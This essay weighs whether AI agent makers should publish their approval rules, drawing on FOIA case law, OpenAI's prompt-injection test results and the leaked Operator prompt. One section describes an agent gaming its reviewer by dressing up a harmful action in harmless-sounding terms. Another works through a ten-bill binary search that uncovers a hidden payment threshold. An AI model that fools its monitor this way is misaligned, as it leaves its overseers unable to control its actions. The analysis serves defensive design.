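The U.S. Freedom of Information Act requires federal agencies to make such directions available, including "administrative staff manuals and instructions to staff that affect a member of the public" (*§ 552. Public information; agency rules, opinions, orders, records, and proceedings*). The D.C. Circuit made clear in *William Jordan et al. v. United States Department of Justice* (1978) that nobody has to ask for them first. *Proactive Disclosures*, a chapter of the Department of Justice's guide to the Act, collects the courts' explanations. The Supreme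 Court found in the Act a "strong congressional aversion to 'secret (agency) law'", and an appeals court described its purpose as notice, "so that each individual can act accordingly".

The cases in the guide show which staff instructions courts have said the public is entitled to see. In 1976 a federal court in Ohio ruled that the public was entitled to memoranda on the sampling plans staff must follow when a tire fails a safety test. In 1999 another court ruled that manuals on military hospital procedures didn't affect the public. A permission rule looks more like the tire memoranda, since it sets what happens when a case meets some condition, and the result affects people outside the organisation. The Act's exemptions, including those for some enforcement methods, still apply to these records.

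### Does it apply to a private product?

The Act covers federal agencies, and there are reasons to hold them to a stricter standard than companies. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) points out that many legal rules exist to protect people against a powerful state, which gives public bodies extra responsibilities, although companies can take similar measures. A business owner who dislikes an agent's rules can cancel the subscription, but still has to deal with the tax office. A permission rule also restricts the agent rather than its user, who won't be fined for breaking it.

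Still, many of the people affected never chose the product. An employee may have to use whichever agent the employer bought, and a supplier may wait weeks for payment because a customer's agent flagged a new account number. Users who did choose the agent may be responsible for what it does, as Google tells users of auto browse. Someone responsible for an agent's purchases has a strong claim to know which ones it will make without asking. So the notice part of the legal argument applies fairly well to private products, even though the company isn't making law.

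*Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) goes further, arguing that AI companies often make public-facing rules internally, though the public doesn't recognise their authority to do so. It proposes that public bodies write the consequential rules, or that industry codes supervised by a regulator set them. On this view, publishing a company's rules would leave the main problem in place, because the company would still have written them. But the paper recommends outside rule-making for systems that meaningfully affect matters such as speech, opportunity or legal outcomes. An agent that files benefit claims would probably qualify, unlike one that renames holiday photos.

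The argument is strongest when a government uses a private company's agent. In *The Many Faces of Secrecy*, Benjamin (2017) calls it "indirect secrecy" when a government outsources its work without extending open-government laws to the contractor. If a benefits office bought an agent that closed some applications itself and sent others to an official, the rule for choosing between them, which would once have been in a staff manual, might be in the vendor's private configuration.

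Fuller did allow some secrecy. In a later book that Benjamin quotes, Fuller accepted it as a "grim necessity" for something like funding a new weapon, but could imagine no emergency that would justify hiding a change in the requirements for a valid will. People need to know those requirements to make a will. By the same reasoning, users need to know an agent's thresholds and exceptions to plan around them, but few honest users need a list of the inputs that fool its detector. Fuller's argument therefore supports publishing the rules more clearly than it supports publishing everything about how the maker enforces them.

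### What people could do with the full text

Supporters argue first that publishing the rules allows informed consent. Chan, in *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence*, gives the example of parents who read how a model should treat children, then switch to another model or add their own safeguards. An owner who could read the invoice agent's rule might accept the $200 limit but remove the exception for electricity. Everyone knowing the same rule also has some value. *Publicity and the Rule of Law* argues that the publicity of law is best understood as common knowledge, meaning that people know the rules and know that others know them. A supplier who knows that every customer's agent stops when an account number changes can phone ahead, and won't take the delay as an accusation.

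Outsiders could also find errors, such as the missing daily cap. They could report cases where the agent doesn't follow its rules, which Chan lists among the benefits of published specs. They could also catch a company favouring itself. In May 2025 xAI's chatbot Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in answers to unrelated questions. The company blamed a rogue employee and published Grok's prompt. The AI Futures Project argues that if the prompt is public, nobody can make such a change without everyone knowing. An agent's maker could make a less noticeable change, such as exempting purchases from its own shop from approval. Users would be unlikely to notice that the agent hadn't asked them, but they could find the exemption if the rules were published.

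If the rules were published, buyers could compare products before paying for one. Chan expects that government clients and companies building on a model could demand evidence about its behaviour. At present they would have trouble comparing the answers. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) notes that a set of documentation templates from NIST, the US standards agency, has no defined field for approval gates. Even if two companies published their rules in full, a buyer might still have to work out whether one's "high risk" means the same as the other's "soft deny".

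Finally, readers could track changes between versions of the rules, as they already can with some system prompts. *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025), a comparison by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, reported in July that Anthropic had published the prompts for its chat apps since August 2024 and committed to logging changes. In a November update, the institute found that xAI regularly released Grok's full prompts, while Google DeepMind and Meta disclosed none for their frontier systems. A log is especially useful for permission rules because an agent asks permission less often when a rule is loosened, and few users will complain about that.

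All of this assumes that the published rules are the ones in use. To deter lying, the AI Futures Project relies on ordinary corporate law, since regulators, investors and journalists punish an outright lie more harshly than silence. It also wants protection for whistleblowers. Chan warns that a company may write vaguer rules if outsiders check whether it follows them. Outsiders can easily catch a breach of "asks above $200" but almost never a breach of "may ask before significant payments". This is a reason to publish the working rules rather than a public summary, because the working rules must be fairly specific for a reviewer model to apply them.

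### Who would read them

Most users won't read forty entries about software deployment, but supporters of full publication usually argue that researchers, journalists and competitors will read them on users' behalf. The AI Agent Index is one example of such scrutiny. The University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* reports that 25 of the 30 products in the index disclosed no internal safety results and 23 had no data from outside testing. A single careful reader can also find omissions. According to the Future of Life Institute, the programmer Simon Willison reported that Anthropic's published prompts left out the descriptions of the model's tools. Chan thinks that when Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, a framework for managing severe risks, it probably led competing developers to publish similar ones.

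People can also look up a rule when they need it. The American requirement to make staff manuals public never depended on citizens reading them in advance. The Justice Department's guide quotes a court's explanation that the requirement helps a citizen who becomes involved in "a controversy with an agency". *Secret Law Revisited* distinguishes secret law from law that few people notice, which it says is not necessarily a problem. It is more critical of legal obscurities that work against citizens' need for information, and a long enough list of exceptions to exceptions might have that effect.

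However, expert readers mostly look at famous products, so a small company's agent may attract none. Nobody outside a business can read the rules its own administrator has added. An expert also cannot consent for anyone else. A journalist who finds nothing alarming in the invoice agent's rules cannot know that one owner's least trusted supplier always bills $190. That owner would have to read at least the line that sets the $200 limit.

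## The case for keeping part of the rules secret

OpenAI's system card for ChatGPT agent lists "some, but not all" of the product's defences against prompt injection. During development, OpenAI's own testers and several cybersecurity organisations attacked the agent to find ways to make it leak data. OpenAI leaves out the details of these attacks and of the fixes that followed "to avoid providing a roadmap for future attackers".

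OpenAI is more open about the actions that need confirmation, and publishes test results for them. The agent asked before 91% of the relevant actions and before 99.9% or 100% of the critical ones, such as financial transactions. OpenAI considers the 91% an underestimate because of limitations in the test. It also discloses some defences it had in place at launch, such as switching off ChatGPT's memory for the agent, so that attackers couldn't use prompt injection to steal its contents, and restricting what the agent's command line could download.

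Those last two defences, like a sandbox, work even if attackers know about them. Monitors and filters are more fragile, because an attacker who knows what they miss can exploit it. A maker can therefore reasonably publish the action classes and fixed limits while withholding its detectors and the attacks that have beaten them.

### What an attacker gains from the details

Suppose a filter catches 99 of every 100 hostile messages from attackers who don't know which one gets through. An attacker who knows can send that one message every time, to every user of the product, and the filter will never catch it. Secrecy forces each attacker to find the gap separately, though it doesn't close it. It also gives the maker time to respond. OpenAI says it can rapidly update its monitors when it learns of new attacks.

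OpenAI's test scores give this some support. The model ignored 99.5% of irrelevant or malicious instructions in synthetic web pages, but only 95% in scenarios based on what human attackers had found. The two tests used different browsing tools, so the difference doesn't measure only what a skilled attacker gains. In a harder test, the model resisted 67% of attempts to make it fetch private data and send it out, compared with 75% for an earlier OpenAI model.

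These scores cover the model alone, without the monitors and filters around it. If a third of such attacks get past the model, the user depends heavily on those monitors and filters, so OpenAI has a good reason not to explain exactly how they work.

The scores also show how much a maker can disclose without giving attackers a method. OpenAI has published which type of attack works best against its model, but not which examples succeeded. A failure rate can help users decide how closely to watch the agent. The list of failures would mainly help attackers and researchers, and a maker can send it to the researchers privately.

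Under this approach, the invoice agent's maker would publish that the agent asks before paying a new payee, and that a payee whose bank details have changed counts as new. It would withhold the instructions given to the model that compares names and the forged invoices that have fooled it. Whether to publish the $200 threshold is a harder decision, because the threshold has no hidden gaps but tempts suppliers to bill just below it, as tax and bank thresholds may also do. A more cautious maker would withhold the figure too, and American law offers some precedent for that.

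### The exemption for enforcement methods

The Freedom of Information Act makes agencies disclose staff manuals that affect the public, but its Exemption 7(E) lets them withhold some enforcement methods. The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, in *Exemption 7(E)*, sets out what the government has to establish:

1. The agency compiled the record for law enforcement purposes.
2. The record would disclose either "techniques and procedures" or "guidelines" for investigations or prosecutions.
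3. Disclosure could reasonably be expected to risk circumvention of the law. Courts disagree about whether this step applies to techniques and procedures as well as guidelines.

The Department of Justice's guide to the exemption explains the distinction with a tax example from the federal appeals court in New York. An instruction to charge only people who evade more than a certain amount of tax is a guideline, because it concerns whether to act. Instructions on how to investigate a suspected evader are a technique. The invoice agent's $200 limit resembles the guideline, and its detector resembles the technique. The boundary isn't sharp, though. In 2022 the same court counted the "triggers" for using a method as part of the technique.

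The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, has called the exemption a "relatively low bar". An agency has to show logically how release might create a risk that someone will use the information to break the law, but it doesn't have to prove that anyone will. One court let the government withhold guidance on processing visa applications because dishonest applicants could tailor their answers to it.

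But courts have refused to protect methods that the public already knows, such as wiretaps and post office boxes. One court ruled that a prison agency couldn't withhold the tactics its staff had used in a riot, because inmates had seen them. Similarly, an agent's users see its rules being applied whenever a prompt appears, and access-control researchers have studied how much people can learn about a confidential policy from such observations.

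Two cases in the guide concern something close to permission rules for human staff. In 2012 a Michigan court allowed the FBI to withhold limits on when its personnel could approve certain techniques. In 2021 a California court ordered the release of a policy on the operational use of social media, because the withheld parts only described how staff get authorisation for undercover work. In another 2021 case, the court ruled against withholding handbook sections that were so general they were very unlikely to help anyone thwart an investigation. By that standard, a list of action classes like OpenAI's would probably be too general to keep secret, but an exact threshold might be specific enough.

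The parallel fits theft better than it fits gaming a limit. The D.C. Circuit defines circumvention as violating a law or escaping the consequences of a past violation. Someone who hides instructions in an invoice to steal money fits that definition. A supplier who sends honest bills of $199 breaks no law, even if the owner would have liked to see them first.

### Why being internal isn't enough

For thirty years agencies also had a broader ground for secrecy. In 1978 Michael Crooker asked the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco and Firearms for a manual that trained new agents to watch premises, vehicles and people. In *Crooker v. Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco & Firearms* (1981), the D.C. Circuit said the reasoning in its own *Jordan* decision would require agencies to disclose virtually all law enforcement manuals, and it rejected that result. It relied on Exemption 2, which covers records "related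 solely to the internal personnel rules and practices of an agency".

According to the Department of Justice's *Significant New Decisions*, the court required that a document be predominantly internal and that its release "significantly risk circumvention of agency regulations or statutes". Lawyers came to call this reading "High 2", to distinguish it from "Low 2", which covered matters such as parking and sick leave.

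High 2 could cover much more than police manuals. Glen Milner, who lived near Puget Sound, asked the Navy for the data and maps it used to store explosives safely at a local base. The Navy refused under Exemption 2, and an appeals court agreed, reasoning that a terrorist could use the maps to find the most damaging target.

The Supreme Court reversed that decision by eight votes to one in *Milner v. Department of the Navy* (2011). Justice Elena Kagan wrote that "personnel" rules concern matters such as hiring, pay and discipline, and that maps of explosions plainly don't. She also pointed out that Congress had borrowed *Crooker*'s language about circumvention for Exemption 7(E) in 1986, which would have been pointless if Exemption 2 already covered those records.

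In *Exemption 2 After the Supreme Court's Ruling in Milner*, the Justice Department's Office of Information Policy acknowledged that *Milner* had overturned thirty years of precedent, and it suggested other ways to protect sensitive records. The Supreme Court had accepted that the Navy's security interest was strong. It named the exemptions for classified documents, records covered by another secrecy statute and law enforcement records whose release could endanger someone, and added that the government could ask Congress for a new exemption.

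Since *Milner*, an agency has needed a more specific ground for withholding a manual than that it is internal and someone might misuse it. Agent makers face no such requirement, but the same distinction is useful for judging their reasons. A company could justify hiding every permission rule it has by calling them internal instructions, but if its reason is that a passage shows which forged invoices its detector misses, that justifies hiding only the passage.

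### A public procedure with secret exceptions

The closest legal parallel to an agent's permission rule is in the Eighth Circuit's *T. Keith Fogg v. IRS* (2024). The case concerns a section of the IRS manual that explains how staff should confirm the identity of callers who claim to represent a taxpayer before releasing that taxpayer's information. Much of the section is public, but the IRS redacted the parts on unusual situations, in which staff use different checks.

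Fogg and another requester asked for the redacted text in 2019. A trial judge ruled for the IRS without reading it, and in 2022 the appeals court sent the case back and ordered the trial court to read it. By then the IRS had voluntarily released some of the missing text, which left five redactions. An IRS supervisor explained what each one covered in as much detail as she could without revealing its content. The trial judge and then the appeals court read the full text and upheld all five.

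The Eighth Circuit applied a stricter test than the "low bar". It held that a 2016 amendment requires an agency to show that disclosure "would" cause harm, not merely that it "could". The IRS supervisor reported that lax checks had let wrongdoers get taxpayer information before, and explained how the redacted details would help them do it again. The court added that past harm wouldn't have been enough without that explanation. The federal trial court in Washington has read the amendment more leniently.

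The invoice agent complicates the argument that makers should always publish exceptions. It pays the usual electricity supplier up to $1,000 without asking, and someone impersonating the supplier would want to know about that exception more than any other part of the rule. The owner also has the most reason to know about it, because it allows the largest unapproved payment. A maker could show the exception to the owner and leave it out of the public documentation.

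Codex similarly lets a company replace the section of OpenAI's public reviewer policy that covers the company's environment. The company's version takes precedence over any policy an individual user has written, and outsiders can read only OpenAI's default.

### The agent as a reader of its own rules

An agent can also read the rules that restrict it, and its training to complete tasks can lead it to look for ways around them. Trębacz and colleagues write that OpenAI monitors Codex for attempts to game the reviewer and stops it after repeated denials partly to make such attempts less likely.

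A detailed rulebook might make this problem worse. The reviewer sees the conversation, the results of the agent's tools and the action the agent wants to take, but not the agent's private reasoning. If an agent knew exactly what the reviewer looked for, it could describe a harmful action in terms that sounded acceptable. Trębacz and colleagues warn that a model that strategically hides its intent may still produce a request that looks benign, and they don't present Auto-review as a protection against this. Later models could also be trained on a published policy, and an agent might then know the rules before its first denial.

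On the other hand, an agent has to know a rule to follow it. If the invoice agent doesn't know that new payees need approval, it will try to pay one and get blocked. If the refusal gives no reason, the agent can't tell whether the problem was the payee, the amount or a fault in the bank's website, and it may well try again another way.

When Codex is denied an action, it receives the reason and an instruction not to work around the denial. It may continue only with a materially safer alternative, and otherwise must stop and ask the user. Within OpenAI, Codex found an acceptable solution after more than half of its denials. Trębacz and colleagues don't compare Codex with an agent that received bare refusals, so the reasons may not explain all of these recoveries, but Codex probably gets something useful from the exchange, given how often it recovers.

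A maker can tell an agent the rule and the reason for a denial without telling it which inputs fool the detector. The maker can also put the most important limits in software that the agent can't change, so knowing about them doesn't help the agent get around them. Neither measure requires hiding the rules from the public, and OpenAI publishes Codex's reviewer policy despite its worries about gaming. Concern about the agent is therefore a better argument for a separate reviewer than for a secret rulebook.

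### Letting auditors read the rest

If a maker withholds part of its rules, users have to trust that the hidden part is sensible and matches the public summary. Restricted disclosure is meant to solve this by having an auditor read everything, test the detectors and report whether the rules work, without revealing the details to attackers. An auditor could also catch a private instruction that contradicts the public rules. Publication alone can't do that, because a company could publish one set of rules and run another.

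Six companies have promised to hire outside auditors. On September 29, 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI). Under the accord, each company should have internal controls, an internal team that checks them, an independent outside auditor who assesses whether the controls work, and an independent board committee that receives the reports (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). In December, Reuters reported that the companies, with SpaceX now listed in place of xAI, had agreed to hire an auditor "to monitor model safety" by December 31, 2026 (*Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, The Jerusalem Post).

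The reported terms don't settle what these auditors may see. Auditors can hardly assess a control without some access to it, but the terms don't entitle them to read a reviewer model's instructions or a list of attacks that got through. The audits may not cover permission rules at all. The accord concentrates on cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and on models that hack or enter systems in unintended ways. A rule against searching for other people's passwords could count as a control against the last of these, but a rule about when to ask before paying a bill or sending an email probably wouldn't.

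The timetable is loose as well. According to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026), the companies must have minimum internal standards for their controls by January 31, 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring the auditors who will assess those controls. The auditors have no deadline for finishing. The pledges are voluntary, though Trump has called the accord morally binding. Amazon and Perplexity, which both make agents, haven't signed.

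The judge's review in the IRS case is a more demanding model for restricted disclosure than the accord's audits. The IRS didn't choose the judge, had to defend each redaction separately, and would have had to release any text it couldn't justify. Under the accord, each company hires its own auditors, who report to a committee of its board. The auditors may do careful work, but the reported terms don't let them order publication or require the companies to show users the findings.

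Even a very good auditor can't give users what they would get from reading the rule. The owner of the small business might learn that an expert had examined the invoice agent and found its limits reasonable, but she still wouldn't know whether the agent would ask her before paying a $240 bill. She therefore couldn't decide whether to leave it running while she is on holiday, or which suppliers to check by hand.

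The maker could solve her problem by showing the full rules to its business customers on confidential terms. But her suppliers would still not know why a payment was late, and a dishonest supplier could also become a customer and see the rules.

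## Can a hidden rule stay hidden?

The case for withholding some of the rules assumes that outsiders can't easily discover them. Sometimes outsiders can get the text itself. They can also work out a rule by probing, which means sending an agent requests and watching which ones it allows. Researchers in access control, the branch of computer security concerned with who may open or change what, studied confidential policies well before AI agents existed, and much of what they found applies to AI agents too.

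### The leaked Operator prompt

In January 2025 OpenAI launched Operator, an agent that used a web browser on its user's behalf. Within the month Johann Rehberger had obtained a copy of its system prompt, and Simon Willison had posted long extracts. According to Willison's *ChatGPT Operator system prompt*, the prompt told Operator to ask for confirmation before the final step of any task with "external side effects". The prompt listed purchases, deletions, edits to data, appointments, messages, account management and moving files. Operator wasn't supposed to ask before intermediate steps, such as adding something to a shopping cart. Willison considered the leaked prompt better documentation than anything OpenAI had officially released.

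OpenAI now publishes similar rules itself in *Computer use*, the developer guide with three levels of confirmation. The guide agrees with the old prompt about purchases, deletions and messages, and neither text sets an amount of money. The guide is looser about moving files and solving CAPTCHAs. Operator had to confirm before it moved files, but the guide lets the user's original request count as approval. Operator's users had to complete CAPTCHAs themselves, but under the guide an agent may solve one after asking. The guide also has a rule about typing sensitive data into forms, which the text Willison quotes does not. These differences don't prove that OpenAI changed its mind, because the prompt was for a consumer product and the guide is advice for developers.

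OpenAI has since published a longer list of action classes than the one that leaked, so it evidently doesn't think such a list needs to be secret. The leak didn't reveal the monitors that run outside the model. Someone who read Operator's prompt learned that Operator was told to distrust instructions on web pages, but not which instructions it would follow anyway.

Makers' source code can also leak. Claude Code's source code was exposed in 2026, although Anthropic already lets users print the default rules for its reviewer.

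### Policies that give away secrets

Some access policies are sensitive because they reveal something about the people who wrote them. Researchers noticed this in automated trust negotiation, in which two computers with no previous relationship build trust by exchanging digital credentials, such as a signed proof of employment. Winsborough and Li explain in *Safety in Automated Trust Negotiation* that the credentials may also be sensitive, so each credential has a policy that controls who may see it.

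Yu and Winslett, in *A Unified Scheme for Resource Protection in Automated Trust Negotiation*, give the example of Alice, who wants to buy medicine from an online shop for the first time. The shop requires a prescription and a credit card, and Alice may want to see its pharmacy licence before she sends either. Each side has to tell the other something about its policy, or neither would know what to send.

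But telling a stranger the policy can be a mistake. Seamons, Winslett and Yu (2001), in *Limiting the Disclosure of Access Control Policies during Automated Trust Negotiation*, showed that policies can themselves contain sensitive information. Yu and Winslett take an example from that work in which project documents are open to anyone with an employee ID from Microsoft or IBM. A stranger who reads this condition can guess that the two companies are working together. In another example, a clinic lets social workers read Alice's record if she has signed a release. Strangers who could read that policy might infer that she has a mental or emotional problem.

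Yu and Winslett solve this by protecting a policy like any other resource, with its own rule about who may read it. The clinic's staff could read the condition about social workers, but strangers couldn't. A social worker could still satisfy the condition without permission to read it, because Alice would have told her which documents to present.

Permission rules can leak information in the same way. Suppose a business adds an exception that lets its invoice agent pay a bankruptcy lawyer any amount without asking. Anyone who read the exception would learn that the business might be in trouble. This is a good reason to keep a customer's additions private, but it doesn't apply to the maker's default rules, which don't mention any customer's affairs.

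Hiding part of a policy also causes misunderstandings. In another of Yu and Winslett's examples, a bank lends only to customers who aren't on its list of bad customers. If the bank leaves this condition out of the policy it shows applicants, Alice might send everything it asks for and believe she has qualified, while the bank believes she hasn't. Yu and Winslett want both sides to agree on whether someone has satisfied a policy. They describe an earlier system that does this by labelling some conditions as prerequisites, so applicants know that meeting them may not be enough. An agent maker that withholds some rules could likewise say that its public list is incomplete. Otherwise, an owner who has read that the agent asks only about new payees will think it is broken when it asks about an old one.

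### Explaining a refusal

When a system refuses a request, a detailed explanation helps the user but may reveal the policy. *Know Why Your Access Was Denied* (Kapadia, Sampemane and Campbell, 2004) proposes a system called Know, designed to tell refused users how to get access without revealing the confidential parts of the policy.

Know represents a policy as a decision diagram, a chart of yes-or-no conditions. Each route through the chart that ends in "allow" is a combination of conditions that would give the user access. Know uses cost functions to choose among these routes, so it can give advice that is easy to follow. A separate meta-policy determines what the user may learn about the policy.

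Suppose a laboratory door opens for staff during working hours, and at any time for managers and members of a secret project. A staff member tries the door at 7 p.m. and it doesn't open. He could get in by waiting until morning, which is easy, or by becoming a manager, which is much harder. Joining the project might also be easy, but the meta-policy forbids any mention of it. A system like Know would therefore tell him to come back at nine.

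Similarly, the invoice agent could tell a supplier whose payment is late that the supplier's bank details have changed and the customer needs to confirm them, without mentioning the $200 limit.

Chowdary and Sural (2026) write in *EXTree* that authorisation systems are still notorious for giving no meaningful feedback when they refuse a request. This can make a system less secure. Xu et al. (2017) studied how system administrators deal with access denials and found that many of their security mistakes came from trial and error. The administrators often granted too much access, which the researchers blamed partly on inadequate feedback. Similarly, a user who can't tell why an agent keeps stopping for approval may switch the approvals off.

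Publishing the action classes removes most of this problem. Claude Code can name the rule behind a denial because Anthropic has already published the rule. A maker that keeps its classes secret has to decide how much to reveal about them with each denial.

### What a yes or no gives away

Even a system that answers only yes or no reveals something about its policy. Becker (2012), in *Information Flow in Trust Management Systems*, analyses how an attacker can use a series of such answers to learn confidential facts. He starts with an example from Gurevich and Neeman, in which a service issues parking permits to anyone who accepts its rules. The service's files also record who is a secret agent.

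Alice requests a permit and submits two signed statements. In the first, she accepts the parking rules if Bob is a secret agent. In the second, she agrees to take the service's word on whether he is. If she gets the permit, Bob is probably an agent. But she can't be certain, because the files might already contain a statement in her name that he is one. So she makes the same request again without the second statement. If the service now refuses, the first permit must have depended on the service's own record, and she knows Bob is an agent.

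Alice learned this by comparing two requests that differed in one respect. A single answer may reveal very little. Becker gives the example of a patient who can't read an item in his own medical record because it contains confidential information about someone else. The patient doesn't learn the reason from the refusal, since there could be several others. Similarly, an employee whose $240 bill brings up a prompt can't tell whether the amount or the payee triggered it. If a $180 bill from the same payee then goes through, it was probably the amount.

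Becker considers two standards for keeping a policy secret. The stricter one, non-interference, requires that the answers an outsider gets don't depend on confidential information at all. He thinks this is too strict because many useful policies violate it, including the one that protects the third party in the patient's record. A hidden threshold also violates it. An agent enforcing a $200 limit must treat $199 and $201 differently, so anyone who sees both results can learn something about the limit.

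The other standard, opacity, requires only that an outsider can't establish a particular secret. *Information leakage in Datalog-based trust management systems* (Becker and Koleini, 2011) gives a procedure for checking whether an attacker with a given set of probes could learn a confidential fact. The procedure works on policies written in a formal logical language. A reviewer model's instructions are in ordinary prose and leave a lot to the model's judgment, so a maker couldn't run the procedure on them and would have to estimate how much its agent gives away.

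### Finding a threshold in ten tries

Suppose the invoice agent asks permission for any bill at or above a certain threshold, and an employee knows that the threshold is a whole-dollar amount between $1 and $1,024. There are 1,024 possible thresholds, and each well-chosen test bill rules out half of those that remain, so the employee needs ten bills to find the exact amount.

Under the rule "ask above $200", the smallest bill that triggers a prompt is $201. The employee starts with a $512 bill, which triggers a prompt, so that minimum is $512 or less. A $256 bill also triggers a prompt, but a $128 bill goes through, so the minimum is between $129 and $256. The next seven bills are for $192, $224, $208, $200, $204, $202 and $201, and the last one confirms that the minimum is $201. In total, the agent has paid three bills, worth $520, and asked about seven.

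A wider range of possible limits hardly helps keep the limit hidden, because doubling the range adds only one test. If the limit could be anything up to about a million dollars, the employee would need twenty bills to find it.

A password with the same number of possibilities would be much harder to find. Princeton CITP's *Security by Obscurity*, a blog post about Kerckhoffs' principle, argues that random keys make good secrets partly because a designer can calculate how hard they are to guess. Someone guessing among 1,024 passwords might need about a thousand attempts, since a wrong guess doesn't reveal whether the answer is higher or lower. A permission prompt does reveal this, so ten tests are enough.

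Many people wouldn't need to know the exact limit. A supplier that raises its bills by $50 each time would trigger a permission request at $250 and conclude that $200 is safe.

The prober has to see what the agent did. An employee may see the prompt directly, while a supplier sees only whether the money arrives on time. A supplier who bills once a month would need ten months to run the full search on a customer. But if the $200 limit is the maker's default, the supplier can buy the product, set it up with test accounts and find the limit in an afternoon, without any customer seeing the test bills.

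### Making probing more expensive

One defence is to limit how many prompts someone can trigger before the agent stops accepting their bills. The table shows how many bills a careful prober would need, in the worst case, to find the exact threshold among the same 1,024 possibilities.

| Prompts the prober can trigger | Bills needed at worst |
|---|---|
| No limit | 10 |
| 3 | 19 |
| 2 | 45 |
| 1 | 1,023 |

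A supplier who can trigger only one prompt has to raise the bill a dollar at a time to find the exact limit, because a larger jump could leave a gap that they couldn't search afterwards. This protects only the exact figure. A supplier who raises the bill in $50 steps can still find a safe amount while triggering a single prompt.

The limits that Anthropic and OpenAI publish for their coding agents are far looser than this. An invoice agent that stopped after three prompts in a row or twenty in total would have interrupted the search for $201 only at the tenth bill, which completes the search.

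A strict limit is also hard on honest people. A plumber whose first three bills are large could be locked out, and the owner would have to handle that account by hand. If the limit applied to the whole business, someone could send a few strange invoices to stop the agent from working.

Logging lets the owner notice a prober's bills, though the prober still needs the same number of them. Few real suppliers send bills for $512, $256, $128 and $192 in quick succession. But someone has to read the log, and a supplier with irregular prices may be wrongly suspected. The log also stores details of everyone's purchases, which is a privacy risk. And the owner's log doesn't record tests that someone ran on their own copy.

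A third defence is to make the threshold random. *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security*, a 2001 draft by the law professor Peter Swire, recommends that designers consider defences that change unpredictably, so that what an attacker learned yesterday is useless today. Suppose the invoice agent picks a new limit at random between $150 and $250 for each bill. It would ask permission for a $200 bill about half the time, so someone testing it with the same bill twice might get two different answers. A supplier who sent ten $200 bills would have about one chance in a thousand of avoiding a prompt on all of them.

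The supplier could still bill $150 every time and never trigger a prompt, so the random range protects only the amounts inside it. To cover smaller bills, the agent could ask about a random 5% of payments below the limit. Someone who sent forty invoices for $199 would then have an 87% chance of triggering at least one prompt. The maker could publish the 5% figure without weakening the check, because nobody could use it to predict which invoices the agent will pick.

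Random rules make an agent less predictable for its owner. If the limit varied between $150 and $250, a monthly bill of $180 would trigger a prompt about three or four times a year, for no reason the owner could see. Swire acknowledges that shifting defences burden authorised users, and mentions that he had to change his password every 90 days when he worked for the federal government. Extra prompts could also worsen approval fatigue. Random spot checks are easier to justify than a random limit, because the owner can understand them and choose how many to accept.

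### When secrecy is worth the trouble

Swire asks more broadly when secrecy helps a defender. His usual example is a pit covered with leaves. It may catch the first trespasser, but anyone who sees this happen will walk around the pit and can tell others where it is. According to his draft, secrecy works best when attackers can't try repeatedly, learn little from an attempt, and can't share what they learn.

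Swire (2004), in *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*, adds the benefits of disclosure to the comparison. Publishing a weakness may help attackers find it, but it may also help defenders fix it or protect themselves. Swire argues that disclosure mostly helps attackers in a military setting, where commanders can identify their own side and order it to improve its defences. It helps defenders more when a system has many independent users and nobody can reach only the friendly ones. An agent sold to the public is this second kind of system.

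Security specialists criticised the model. Shostack (2004), in *Swire on Disclosure*, liked the paper but thought it underestimated how hard it is to know what attackers learn from an attempt. A defender who guesses too low will make bad decisions, such as assuming a flaw will take weeks to find. Swire replied that this is often hard to estimate. Aitel (2004), in *Re: Security & Obscurity*, was much harsher, calling the analogies worthless and the claims untestable. He also pointed out that people who look for flaws usually study a copy of the program they fully control, so a trap that freezes the program doesn't bother them.

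Aitel's point about copies matters a great deal for agents, and in Swire's model it is a case of unlimited attempts. The model uses only rankings of high and low, so a maker can't use it to estimate how long a secret will last, but can use it to decide which secrets are worth keeping.

Action classes are hard to keep secret because ordinary users see them in every confirmation and can post what they see. Operator's whole list was online within a month of its launch. Publishing the classes tells an attacker little more than they could learn from a week of normal use.

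Whether a threshold can stay secret depends largely on who chose it. Anyone with a copy of the product can find a default limit and tell everyone else, who can then use it against every customer who kept the default. If the owner replaces $200 with her own figure, a supplier can test it only by sending her real bills, and the result is useless against other businesses. Her limit then shares one advantage that the Princeton post attributes to keys, that losing one secret doesn't expose everybody. It is still weaker than a key, since ten bills would reveal it. A maker can therefore publish the default, where secrecy achieves little, and encourage customers to choose their own limits and keep them private.

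Detectors are the best candidates for secrecy, although attackers can probe them too. If a forged invoice gets through, the attacker learns that this forgery works, but not why or what else would work. Each attempt teaches the attacker less than a test of a threshold, where every answer halves the range of possible values. But a forgery that works is easy to share, and others can use it until the maker updates the detector. How much time secrecy gives the maker depends on how quickly attackers learn, which Shostack said is hard to estimate.

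Swire found some reason for optimism here. The security experts he interviewed for the 2001 draft told him that knowledge of new attacks often spread surprisingly slowly. Many attackers followed a script that someone else had written, and if step 23 failed they didn't know what to do. This evidence is old, and an attacker who gets stuck today can ask a language model for help.

A detector also stays secret longer if it doesn't react visibly. Swire contrasts the pit with a hidden camera, which trespassers can walk past many times without noticing. He concludes that the case for keeping surveillance secret holds up much better on computer networks than the case for hiding other defences. If a detector blocks a forged invoice immediately, the forger knows to try something else. If the invoice isn't due for thirty days, the agent could acknowledge it as usual and warn the owner privately, and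 the forger would learn nothing until the payment failed to arrive. This only works when there is time to spare. An agent about to delete a folder has to stop before it does anything else, and anyone watching will notice.

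## Do people exploit published thresholds?

Anyone with a copy of a product can work out its default threshold by testing it, so the harm from publishing the threshold depends on what people do once they know it. Financial regulators have published exact thresholds for decades, and some people try to stay just below them.

### The $10,000 cash report

US banks have to tell the government when a customer's cash transactions exceed $10,000 in a day. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, reported in December 2024 that the Treasury had set this figure in 1972 and never adjusted it for inflation.

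Some customers avoid the report by structuring, which means splitting their cash into smaller deposits. A person with $27,000 might deposit $9,000 on each of three days. Making all three deposits on one day wouldn't work, because the limit applies to the day's total.

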